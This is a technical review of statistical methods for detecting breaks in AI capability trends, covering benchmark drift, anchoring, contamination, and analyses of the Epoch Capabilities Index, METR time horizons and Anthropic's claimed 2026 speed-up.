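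If the speed-up came three-quarters of the way through, typical growth would be 0.25 below the overall average before the break and 0.75 above it afterwards. The Z test might then reject, but only because the faster growth would look like a larger variance. Subtracting a separate average for each part would avoid this error but also remove the speed-up from the data. To detect faster growth, an analyst has to compare the average growth rates before and after the break.

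## Can these tests be run on benchmark scores?

Comparing growth rates before and after a candidate break date is meaningful only if a point of capability represents the same improvement in both periods. Tests for stable loadings check something close to this in economic data. But economists designed those tests for about a hundred series without trends, with a value for nearly every series at every date, and benchmark data meet almost none of these conditions.

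### How benchmark data differ from economic data

In Bai and colleagues' simulations, the tests for stable loadings often missed moderate breaks even with 100 series and 100 periods. The ECI has 59 benchmarks, but only 18 models set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026. Ho and colleagues also had an average of only 35 models per benchmark, so even if a break date split a typical benchmark's scores evenly, each side would have only 17 or 18 models.

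The gaps aren't random, either. There is little reason to run a 2026 model on a test that its predecessors had already mastered, or a 2022 model on one where it would score zero. The available scores therefore tend to pair old models with old benchmarks and new models with new ones. Any comparison between the oldest and newest models depends on the models and benchmarks in between, and an error at one point in that chain shifts everything after it.

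Scores are also bounded, so they flatten as they near 100%. In a linear factor model, this flattening would look like a fall in the benchmark's loading, as in the WinoGrande example.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. It groups METR's tasks by how long people take to complete them and measures how fast models' success rates rose before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It then fits a Rasch model, an item-response model in which every task has the same discrimination, allowing ability to rise over time but keeping each task's difficulty fixed. The table gives the rise in success rates in percentage points a year.

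| Human working time | Before | After | After, predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

In the raw percentages, nearly every group of tasks seems to have changed its relationship to overall progress. The Rasch model reproduces most of this pattern with a single rising ability, because short tasks were reaching the ceiling while longer ones were entering the steep part of the curve. The model fits the 1-to-4-minute tasks badly and underestimates progress on the longest ones, so some of the change may be real.

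Testing the parameters of the S-shaped curve therefore makes more sense than testing linear loadings, but the result then depends on the curve having the right shape. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that people design benchmarks to separate current and near-future models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, models could still move through successive benchmarks at the old pace. An item-response model can detect such a slowdown, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, but it could matter more when testing for a slope break.

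Test conditions can also change along with the models. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that test theory treats any variation in scores that ability doesn't explain as random error. AI models respond systematically to phrasing, sampling settings and system prompts, so these errors need not average out. In METR's data, newer models almost always ran with newer agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in many steps. An improvement in the software would look like an improvement in the models. When Meng and colleagues looked for one version of this software that covered both periods on the longest tasks, only one model released after September 2024 remained.

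### Drift and anchors

Educational testers face a similar problem when they reuse exam questions from year to year. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. When the groups come from different years, testers call this item-parameter drift, meaning that the question's difficulty or discrimination has changed. In an index such as the ECI, each benchmark corresponds to an exam question.

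A common test is a logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(G × θ)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is ability, and G is 0 for the earlier group and 1 for the later one. If β₃ isn't zero, the question's discrimination has changed, which is the counterpart of a break in a loading. If only β₂ differs from zero, the question has become easier or harder by the same amount for everyone, which is closer to a level shift in one series' idiosyncratic component.

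The regression needs an estimate of ability that doesn't depend on the drift. Suppose a later model's scores on four benchmarks imply capabilities of 150, 150, 150 and 158. Their average is 152, which makes the first three benchmarks look 2 points harder than before and the fourth 6 points easier. If the analyst treats the first three as anchors, meaning benchmarks assumed not to have drifted, the model's capability is 150 and the fourth benchmark has become 8 points easier. If the four values were 150, 150, 158 and 158, the analyst couldn't tell from the scores whether two benchmarks had become easier or the other two harder. If all four became 8 points easier, the result would look exactly like 8 points of real progress.

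Testers try to choose anchors less arbitrarily through purification. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) describes this as removing the questions that show DIF, re-estimating ability from the rest, and repeating. It can work only if most of the candidate anchors are stable.

Anchors can also link two periods that the analyst has fitted separately. Each fit has its own arbitrary scale, so the analyst needs two numbers, A and B, to convert one to the other:

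capability on the earlier scale = A × capability on the later scale + B

One simple method sets A to the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the earlier fit divided by their standard deviation in the later fit, and chooses B so that the averages match. The conversion multiplies growth in the later period by A, so a drifting anchor can make growth appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 130, 140 and 150 in the earlier period, and the only change is that some questions from the hardest one leak, which lowers its difficulty in the later fit to 146. A is then 1.24, and true growth of 12 points a year is converted to 14.8.

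*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses a form of purification for this kind of link. It removes the 10% of anchors that deviate most from a provisional link, refits the link, and repeats this up to five times. With only three anchors, purification can remove the wrong one. In the example, the middle anchor deviates most, although it hasn't changed.

Another option is to keep the anchors' parameters fixed as the collection of tests grows. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposed this for tasks shared by successive versions of a leaderboard. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar method on 395 models and six benchmarks, adding one benchmark at a time. With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, it predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. Reliable results required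 about 100 reference models on these benchmarks, but 25 were enough for a second collection, the subjects in MMLU.

Fixing the anchors keeps old scores from changing when someone adds a benchmark, but this method assumes the anchors are stable without testing whether they are. Habba and colleagues added the benchmarks in random order, so their results don't show whether anchors stay stable over calendar time.

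### How leaks and targeted training would appear

If questions leak into training data, the benchmark becomes easier for models that have memorized the answers. A model that would otherwise score 40% would score 46% if it had memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions. This would raise the capability implied by its score by 3 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, and by 1.2 points on one with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. If every model memorized the same questions, they would no longer separate strong models from weak ones, so the benchmark's discrimination would fall too.

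An analyst who has models' answers to individual questions can look for other signs of leaks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) fitted a statistical model that gives each question a guessing rate, the chance that even a very weak AI model answers it correctly. Many questions in several benchmarks had unusually high rates, which could indicate leaks. Multiple-choice questions with implausible wrong answers might produce the same result.

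Targeted training on a type of task also makes a benchmark easier relative to the others, but the models may have gained a real skill. Rewording the questions helps separate the two cases, because a skill should carry over to a paraphrase better than a memorized answer does. Xiao and Cheng tested this with models that other researchers had trained on leaked test questions. After correcting for differences in difficulty between the two versions, these models scored 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no such advantage. The correction mattered because, on one benchmark, even models that had not trained on leaked questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method also failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, although testing with newly written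 questions did detect them.

Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models on four benchmarks. The rankings from original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but leaks could still distort trends. If leaks gradually spread to all new models, they would raise every new score by a similar amount and make progress look faster without changing the ranking within each generation.

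### What researchers have tested so far

Researchers have looked for DIF between languages and between families of models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used 63 anchor questions to test 187 others from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of the tested questions were significantly easier or harder than in English for models of the same ability.

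Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared model families such as Llama and Qwen on five benchmarks. They rescored the models on the half of the questions that differed least between families. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other switched order, far more than with random halves of the questions. Such switches matter for a frontier series because a tiny lead can decide whether a model sets a record.

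Human ratings of a model can drift even when the model does not change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked people's comparisons of answers from 18 unchanged models. The share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the change seen in other unchanged models over the same months reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. The unchanged models served as anchors, and rerunning old models could do the same for automated benchmarks.

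Dividing benchmark results by date has proved harder. Xiao and Cheng tried to find leaks by comparing models released before and after each benchmark. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no earlier models to compare. A larger dataset had only a few earlier models, all much weaker than the later ones. The direction of the estimated effect on one benchmark in that dataset depended on how they weighted the questions. Meng and colleagues had the same difficulty with mathematics contests from 2025, for which at most two models from before September 2024 had results.

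They did manage to test for drift by date on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that models answer without agent software. The data covered 66 models and 1,055 problems, which people had already labeled easy, medium or hard. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, which served as anchors, and then fitted the results on the hard ones:

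ln[p / (1 − p)] = α θ̂_m + c_i + δ × post_m

θ̂_m is the estimated ability of model m, c_i is a constant for problem i, and post_m is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. With α set to 1, δ was 0.40, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25% for the same estimated ability.

Meng and colleagues had to choose α because they couldn't estimate it reliably together with δ. Their best estimate of α from other calculations, 0.83, gave a larger shift of 0.74, but the shift would disappear if α were about 1.22. Their equation can detect that hard problems became easier relative to the others, but it can't detect the counterpart of a loading break because it has no term for a change in discrimination over time.

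The size of the shift is also uncertain. With α at 1, resampling models gave a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.60, but resampling the 11 developers gave an interval that included zero. Before a small correction for bias, leaving out OpenAI reduced the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The shift also grew over time, which suggests gradual drift more than a break in September 2024.

None of these studies tests whether the benchmarks in a broad index such as the ECI have kept the same difficulty and discrimination over time. Such a test would need precise estimates from few models, which may not be possible. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can be unreliable when the set of models is small or its abilities are unevenly distributed.

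Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they split their models at random and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On two safety benchmarks, the questions kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination on average. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised this to 68% and 76%. Because the halves were random, drift can't explain the loss. A simple comparison of discriminations before and after a date could therefore easily suggest loading breaks that never happened.

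### Testing for a change in slope

Suppose that the analyst is satisfied that drift is small. A simple test for a speed-up fits a line to the record-setting models' scores and allows its slope to change at date τ:

C_m = a + b t_m + d × max(t_m − τ, 0) + error

Here t_m is the release date of model m, b is the growth rate before τ, and d is the change in that rate. The t-statistic is the estimate of d divided by its standard error.

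For example, take six models in each of two consecutive two-year windows, evenly spaced from the start of each window to its end. Growth is 8 points a year in the first window and 15 in the second, and the models' scores scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 3 points. Within each window, the squared distances of the release dates from their average add up to 2.8. The standard error of each slope is therefore 3/√2.8, or 1.79, and that of the difference is 1.79 × √2, or 2.54. This gives

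t = (15 − 8) / 2.54 ≈ 2.8

If the analyst fixed the break date beforehand, t has to exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level. It does, so the change in growth is significant by this standard. If the analyst searched for the date, Andrews's threshold of 8.68 applies to the square of t, so t has to exceed 2.95. It falls just short of that, even though growth has nearly doubled.

With so few models, small changes in release dates can affect the result. If the first model in each window came out two months after the window's start and the last came out two months before its end, with the rest still evenly spaced, t would fall to 2.3.

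Andrews's threshold doesn't strictly apply here because the explanatory variable is time. Trending data need their own thresholds, which an analyst can obtain by simulation. Boldea and Hall describe a bootstrap for regressions in general. The analyst fits the model without a break, multiplies each residual by a random number (for example, by flipping its sign at random), and adds the results to the fitted values. This gives a new data set with no break. The analyst repeats this 400 or 1,000 times, records the largest test statistic from each data set, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

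Boldea and Hall also advise estimating the size of the errors from the fit without a break, because the usual method produces too many false positives in small samples. In the example, this lowers t from 2.8 to 2.1, although the simulated threshold falls too.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A bootstrap of this kind still treats the capability scores as exact. Independent errors in the scores matter little because they already add to the scatter around the line, but shared errors don't show up there. If the index places the hardest benchmarks too far up the scale, it stretches the distances between all the later models, which can still fall close to a line that is too steep.

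Suppose the scale for the later period, like A in the earlier example, has a standard error of 10%. This adds an uncertainty of 1.5 points a year to the later slope of 15. The standard error of the difference in slopes rises from 2.54 to 2.95, and t falls from 2.8 to 2.4. With a standard error of 20%, t is 1.8, which isn't significant even for a break date fixed beforehand.

The analyst has to repeat the whole estimation for every bootstrap sample, because the published interval for each model doesn't show how the errors in different models' scores are related. Meng and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by re-estimating every model's ability each time they resampled their data. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* similarly recalculates the link between periods for every draw from the range of plausible parameter values. With Epoch's Bayesian fit,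 an analyst could take one complete set of model scores from each draw and estimate the change in slope for each set.

Each repetition also has to choose the record-setters again. GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.29 points would disappear in many samples, and a different set of models would then form the frontier series. Ho and colleagues call their own method of detecting accelerations ad hoc, partly because it often reported accelerations in simulated data that had none, and they suggest looking for better methods in the time-series literature.

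### A possible procedure

The following steps combine the methods above. They are a suggestion assembled from these parts, not an established practice.

1. Before looking at the trend, choose the index, the rule for selecting record-setters and either one break date or a range of dates to search. Require at least four models on each side, since a line through two points always fits perfectly.
2. Choose anchor benchmarks that models on both sides of the break have taken under similar conditions, without scoring close to 0% or 100%. Where old models are still available, rerun some of them with the current test setup.
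3. Estimate capabilities from the anchors alone and check every other benchmark for a shift in difficulty. Repeat the check with different anchors and several plausible discriminations, because the data may be too thin to estimate a change in discrimination.
4. Refit the index with the anchors' parameters fixed, and give each benchmark that has drifted separate parameters before and after the break. Select the record-setters, and calculate t for the change in slope at every admissible date. Keep the largest value.
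5. Simulate the same history without a break. Give the models capabilities that follow a single trend with realistic scatter, and generate scores only for the pairs of models and benchmarks that have real ones. Repeat step 4 on the simulated scores, including the refit and the search. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulations with a statistic at least as large as the real one.
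6. Run the simulation again with a known speed-up, such as a doubling of the growth rate, to measure how often the procedure would detect it. If it rarely does, a result of "no break" means little.
7. Estimate the size of the change with an interval that comes from refitting the index in every bootstrap sample. Then leave out each benchmark and each developer in turn to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

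## Did the common factor speed up in 2024?

The main published analyses of the ECI follow only some of these steps. They agree that the best scores began rising roughly twice as fast around 2024. It is harder to tell whether growth sped up at one date or gradually, and how much of the change came from the measuring instrument.

### The first estimate

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one change of slope to the scores of record-setting models from 2023 onwards, and estimated the date of the change along with the slopes. The best-fitting date was April 2024. Scores grew by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year afterwards. On their original scale, which these units refer to, GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

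The ratio of the two slopes is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set for detecting an acceleration. Their rule doesn't account for how precisely the slopes are estimated, so it isn't a significance test. If growth had exactly doubled, a noisy but unbiased estimate would fall below 2 about half the time.

When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the date moved to mid-2024. They also extended the trend as of the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that starting point as the hardest case because reasoning models were just appearing. Every record after October 2024 came from a reasoning model.

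### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. They generated models whose capabilities rose linearly and then faster after a known date, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. The example they describe has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores close to 0% or 100%.

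When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

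The method also reported accelerations in histories that had none. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window, whereas a conventional test aims for 5%. Quick detection makes false positives more likely, because a rule that responds to two or three months of new models will also respond to a few lucky scores. A detection is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

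Even 38% may be too low for real data. The simulations, as Ho and colleagues describe them, include no drift in the benchmarks, so their false positives come only from noise.

### The same break on the current scale

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the current ECI scale, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two line segments that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

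| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

Epoch compared this two-segment fit with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. Lower values are better. The two-segment fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

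The resampling suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But it reuses a history that may contain a break, so it can't show how often steady progress would appear to contain one.

The AIC values allow a rough break test. Removing the penalties, which are 4 for the straight line and 8 for the two segments, gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 44.8 − 35.6 = 9.2. That is far above the 3.8 needed for a date fixed in advance, but only just above Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for a date found by searching. If the size of the errors is estimated from the fit without a break, as Boldea and Hall advise, the statistic falls to about 7, below Andrews's threshold. That threshold isn't exact for a bend in a trend line, so only a simulation could settle the matter. Still, the 17 records provide moderate evidence of a break.

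In a shorter statement of the result, Epoch AI advised caution about ECI estimates from before 2023. These estimates matter a lot here because four of the six records before the break date come from that period. One of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, scores 110 with a 90% interval from 94 to 127, which includes GPT-4's score of 126.

Taken at face value, the early scores don't show steady slow growth either. The record rose by 22 points between December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by less than one point over the next year. The slope of 8.3 is an average over these two periods. Epoch reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't change its conclusions much, but without them only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus remain from before April 8, 2024.

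### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a straight line with one that bends once, but didn't include curves that steepen gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including ones that steepen gradually. In the equations for these curves, y is the capability score and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
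| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
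| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Epoch fitted these curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. For each metric, it used the plain series of record-setters and the three alternative versions described earlier.

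A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It used expanding-window validation, fitting each curve to the early data, measuring its errors on later scores, then adding one observation and repeating. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rely mainly on the six months after each window.

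A straight line does badly on this kind of test. In the data from Epoch's earlier analysis, a line fitted to the six records from March 2022 to May 2024 predicts a score of 132 for mid-December 2024, but OpenAI's o1, released then, scored 142.

The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models' scores made a one-off jump, then grew about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions of the data.

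### A jump, a bend or a gradual rise

Epoch AI updated the two lines with data from September 1, 2026 and left out models from before 2023. The reasoning frontier rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier by 6. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

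This jump may explain why the earlier analyses put the break in April, several months before the first reasoning models. Those analyses required the two segments to meet, so their fitted line could not jump. Epoch's reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A method that allows only a bend will therefore tend to place the break too early, even if nothing changed until September.

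However, the non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. A single line with a slope of 6 doesn't show this change. GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, so the slow first year could partly be due to error in its score. But if the change is real, reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up.

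Epoch acknowledges that its labels don't isolate one cause. Over the same few months, developers also let models use more computing power when answering and used more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. Epoch also proposed the split already knowing that reasoning models had done well. OpenAI released 10 of the 13 models on the reasoning frontier, so the change may largely reflect one company's progress.

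Several of the curves that steepen gradually did nearly as well as the reasoning split. Epoch repeated the comparison with single observations or blocks of consecutive days removed, and counted a curve as close to the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, and says that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

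The data can't show whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly, because the two patterns can produce similar scores. Suppose growth rises steadily from 6 points a year to 18 over four years. A line that rises by 8 points a year for two years and 16 for the next two reaches the same total of 48 points, and the two never differ by more than 2 points along the way. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 Turbo's score alone is almost 6 points wide. If both patterns continued for another two years, they would be 10 points apart.

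The comparison is therefore good evidence that three of the metrics haven't grown at a constant rate since 2023, but it doesn't establish that their growth rates changed at one date.

The three metrics also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up. The mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, such as FrontierMath, and all three metrics cover many of the same models. Epoch notes that the metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and developers have made them a priority. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

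### The WeirdML exception

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, and Epoch found no sign of an acceleration. One of Epoch's two explanations is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, so its benefits may not have carried over.

The other explanation is that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which gives a test little power. For example, if four models were spread evenly over one year and their scores scattered around the trend by 3 points, the standard error of their growth rate would be 4 points a year. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year would be less than twice that standard error, even if the later rate were known exactly.

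*WeirdML Time Horizons* also supports the straight line. It converts WeirdML results into time horizons, using language models' estimates of how long people would need for each task. A single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, with the horizon doubling about every five months. This isn't independent confirmation, because the underlying benchmark is the same, but it does show that progress can be fast without accelerating.

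If the explanation is low power, WeirdML hardly counts against a general speed-up. If the benefits of new training methods did not carry over, the speed-up was real but narrower than the ECI suggests.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon metric, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues compare their result with a change in this doubling time from seven months to four, which would be a 75% speed-up. Epoch AI estimated a smaller speed-up, of 40%, and dated it to October 2024.

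These estimates depend on the tasks used. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks and new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked 26% faster, though the two sets of models largely overlapped.

Some of the acceleration may also have occurred because horizons lengthen easily between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. In the METR data on Epoch's page, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. So the best models passed through most of this range just before and during the apparent acceleration.

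Growth did not slow again once models left the range, as it should have if that explanation were complete. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. This is evidence of a real speed-up, though Claude Opus 4.5's interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. At the lower end, the doubling time would be more than seven months, about the same as the old trend.

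### Could the instrument have changed?

Lewis argues that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement problem, in which case their agreement would not confirm a speed-up. METR's original collection combines very short software tasks, which make up about the easiest quarter, with longer ones. The share of tasks that models complete began to rise faster at about the point where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models of similar ability, the share would start rising faster there even if progress were steady.

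The ECI changed in a similar way. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. When Lewis refitted the index, benchmarks from 2024 or later had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, or about twice without regularization. He thinks the general factor may have shifted towards the skills that were improving fastest.

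WeirdML, a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, shows no acceleration, which fits this account. Lewis also thinks the mathematics index bends less than the ECI, as he would expect from a smaller change in discrimination, but he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

Higher discrimination doesn't by itself create a break in the ECI, because the index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. Lewis accepts that the pattern fits a real acceleration equally well. He also notes that most test results come from recent models, so older, easier benchmarks may have low estimated slopes because those models score near the maximum on them.

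Neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch tested the benchmarks for drift when they searched for an acceleration. Refitting the ECI with only older benchmarks would partly substitute for that test, but Lewis doubts it would settle the question, because it would leave so little data that a real change in the trend could go undetected.

The nearest check comes from Ho and colleagues, who designed it to look for benchmark gaming. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated capabilities first from benchmarks on which leading developers publish results, and then from benchmarks on which those developers don't. Scores from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence that developers were not just training for the tests whose results they publish. But the check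 compares two groups of recent benchmarks, so it can't show whether recent and older benchmarks measure the same ability.

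## Was there a second break in late 2025 or 2026?

OpenAI's models set most of the records behind the 2024 estimate, but the case for a second speed-up began with a single Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and published its score on the AECI, the company's own version of the index. The score was well above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models.

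### One model above the trend

Anthropic fitted two lines that met at a break and tried different models as the break point. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Moving the break by one release more than doubled the estimated speed-up because, with the later date, the second slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

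Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

The frontier series includes only models that set a record, so it includes Mythos Preview, which suggested a break, but not Opus 4.7, which scored lower and didn't suggest one. However, Anthropic must have developed the two models at about the same time, so Opus 4.7's score couldn't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

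Outsiders could do little to check any of this because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, uses values read off the plot. A single high score could reflect luck, an unusually large training run, or the start of a steeper trend.

### METR's estimate

By the autumn there were more models to look at, including some that Anthropic had not released. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's resulting estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

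Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the interval is far from 1. On a logarithmic scale, the lower end of the interval is 0.24 below the estimate, and a ratio of 1 is 0.64 below it. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate is about five standard errors from "no change". Andrews's threshold for a break date found by searching the data is about three standard errors, so the result would still be significant even if October 2025 had been chosen because the scores rise there. However, this calculation takes METR's main method as given and ignores errors that many scores share.

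The choice of method makes a bigger difference. Across alternative analyses, the ratio ranged from 1.1, almost no speed-up, to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores, the ones that determine the later slope, the least precise.

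The unreleased models strengthened the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a one-time jump at Mythos Preview but no change in the underlying rate of progress. He reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier reports, to about 1.9.

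Unreleased models have no release date, so METR had to date them another way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Companies usually use a model internally before they release it, so mixing internal and public dates can distort the slope. If scores rise by 24 points between two public releases twelve months apart, the slope is 24 points a year. Dating only the later model by internal use, two months earlier, raises the slope to 28.8. Brinsa's description suggests that METR put all the models on the same timeline, which would avoid this problem.

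When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

Readers can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

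### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A one-off jump and a lasting change in slope could have produced almost the same score in April 2026. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year. The table shows how far above that trend the best model would be in three hypothetical scenarios.

| What happened | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points in April, then the old rate | 0 | 6 | 6 |
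| Growth doubled in October 2025 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Jump of 6 points in April, then growth 1.63 times as fast | 0 | 6 | 10.7 |

In April the histories differ by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score, but by October the first two are 9 points apart. The models that came after Mythos Preview, including the unreleased ones, are therefore much more informative about which history is correct than Mythos Preview itself.

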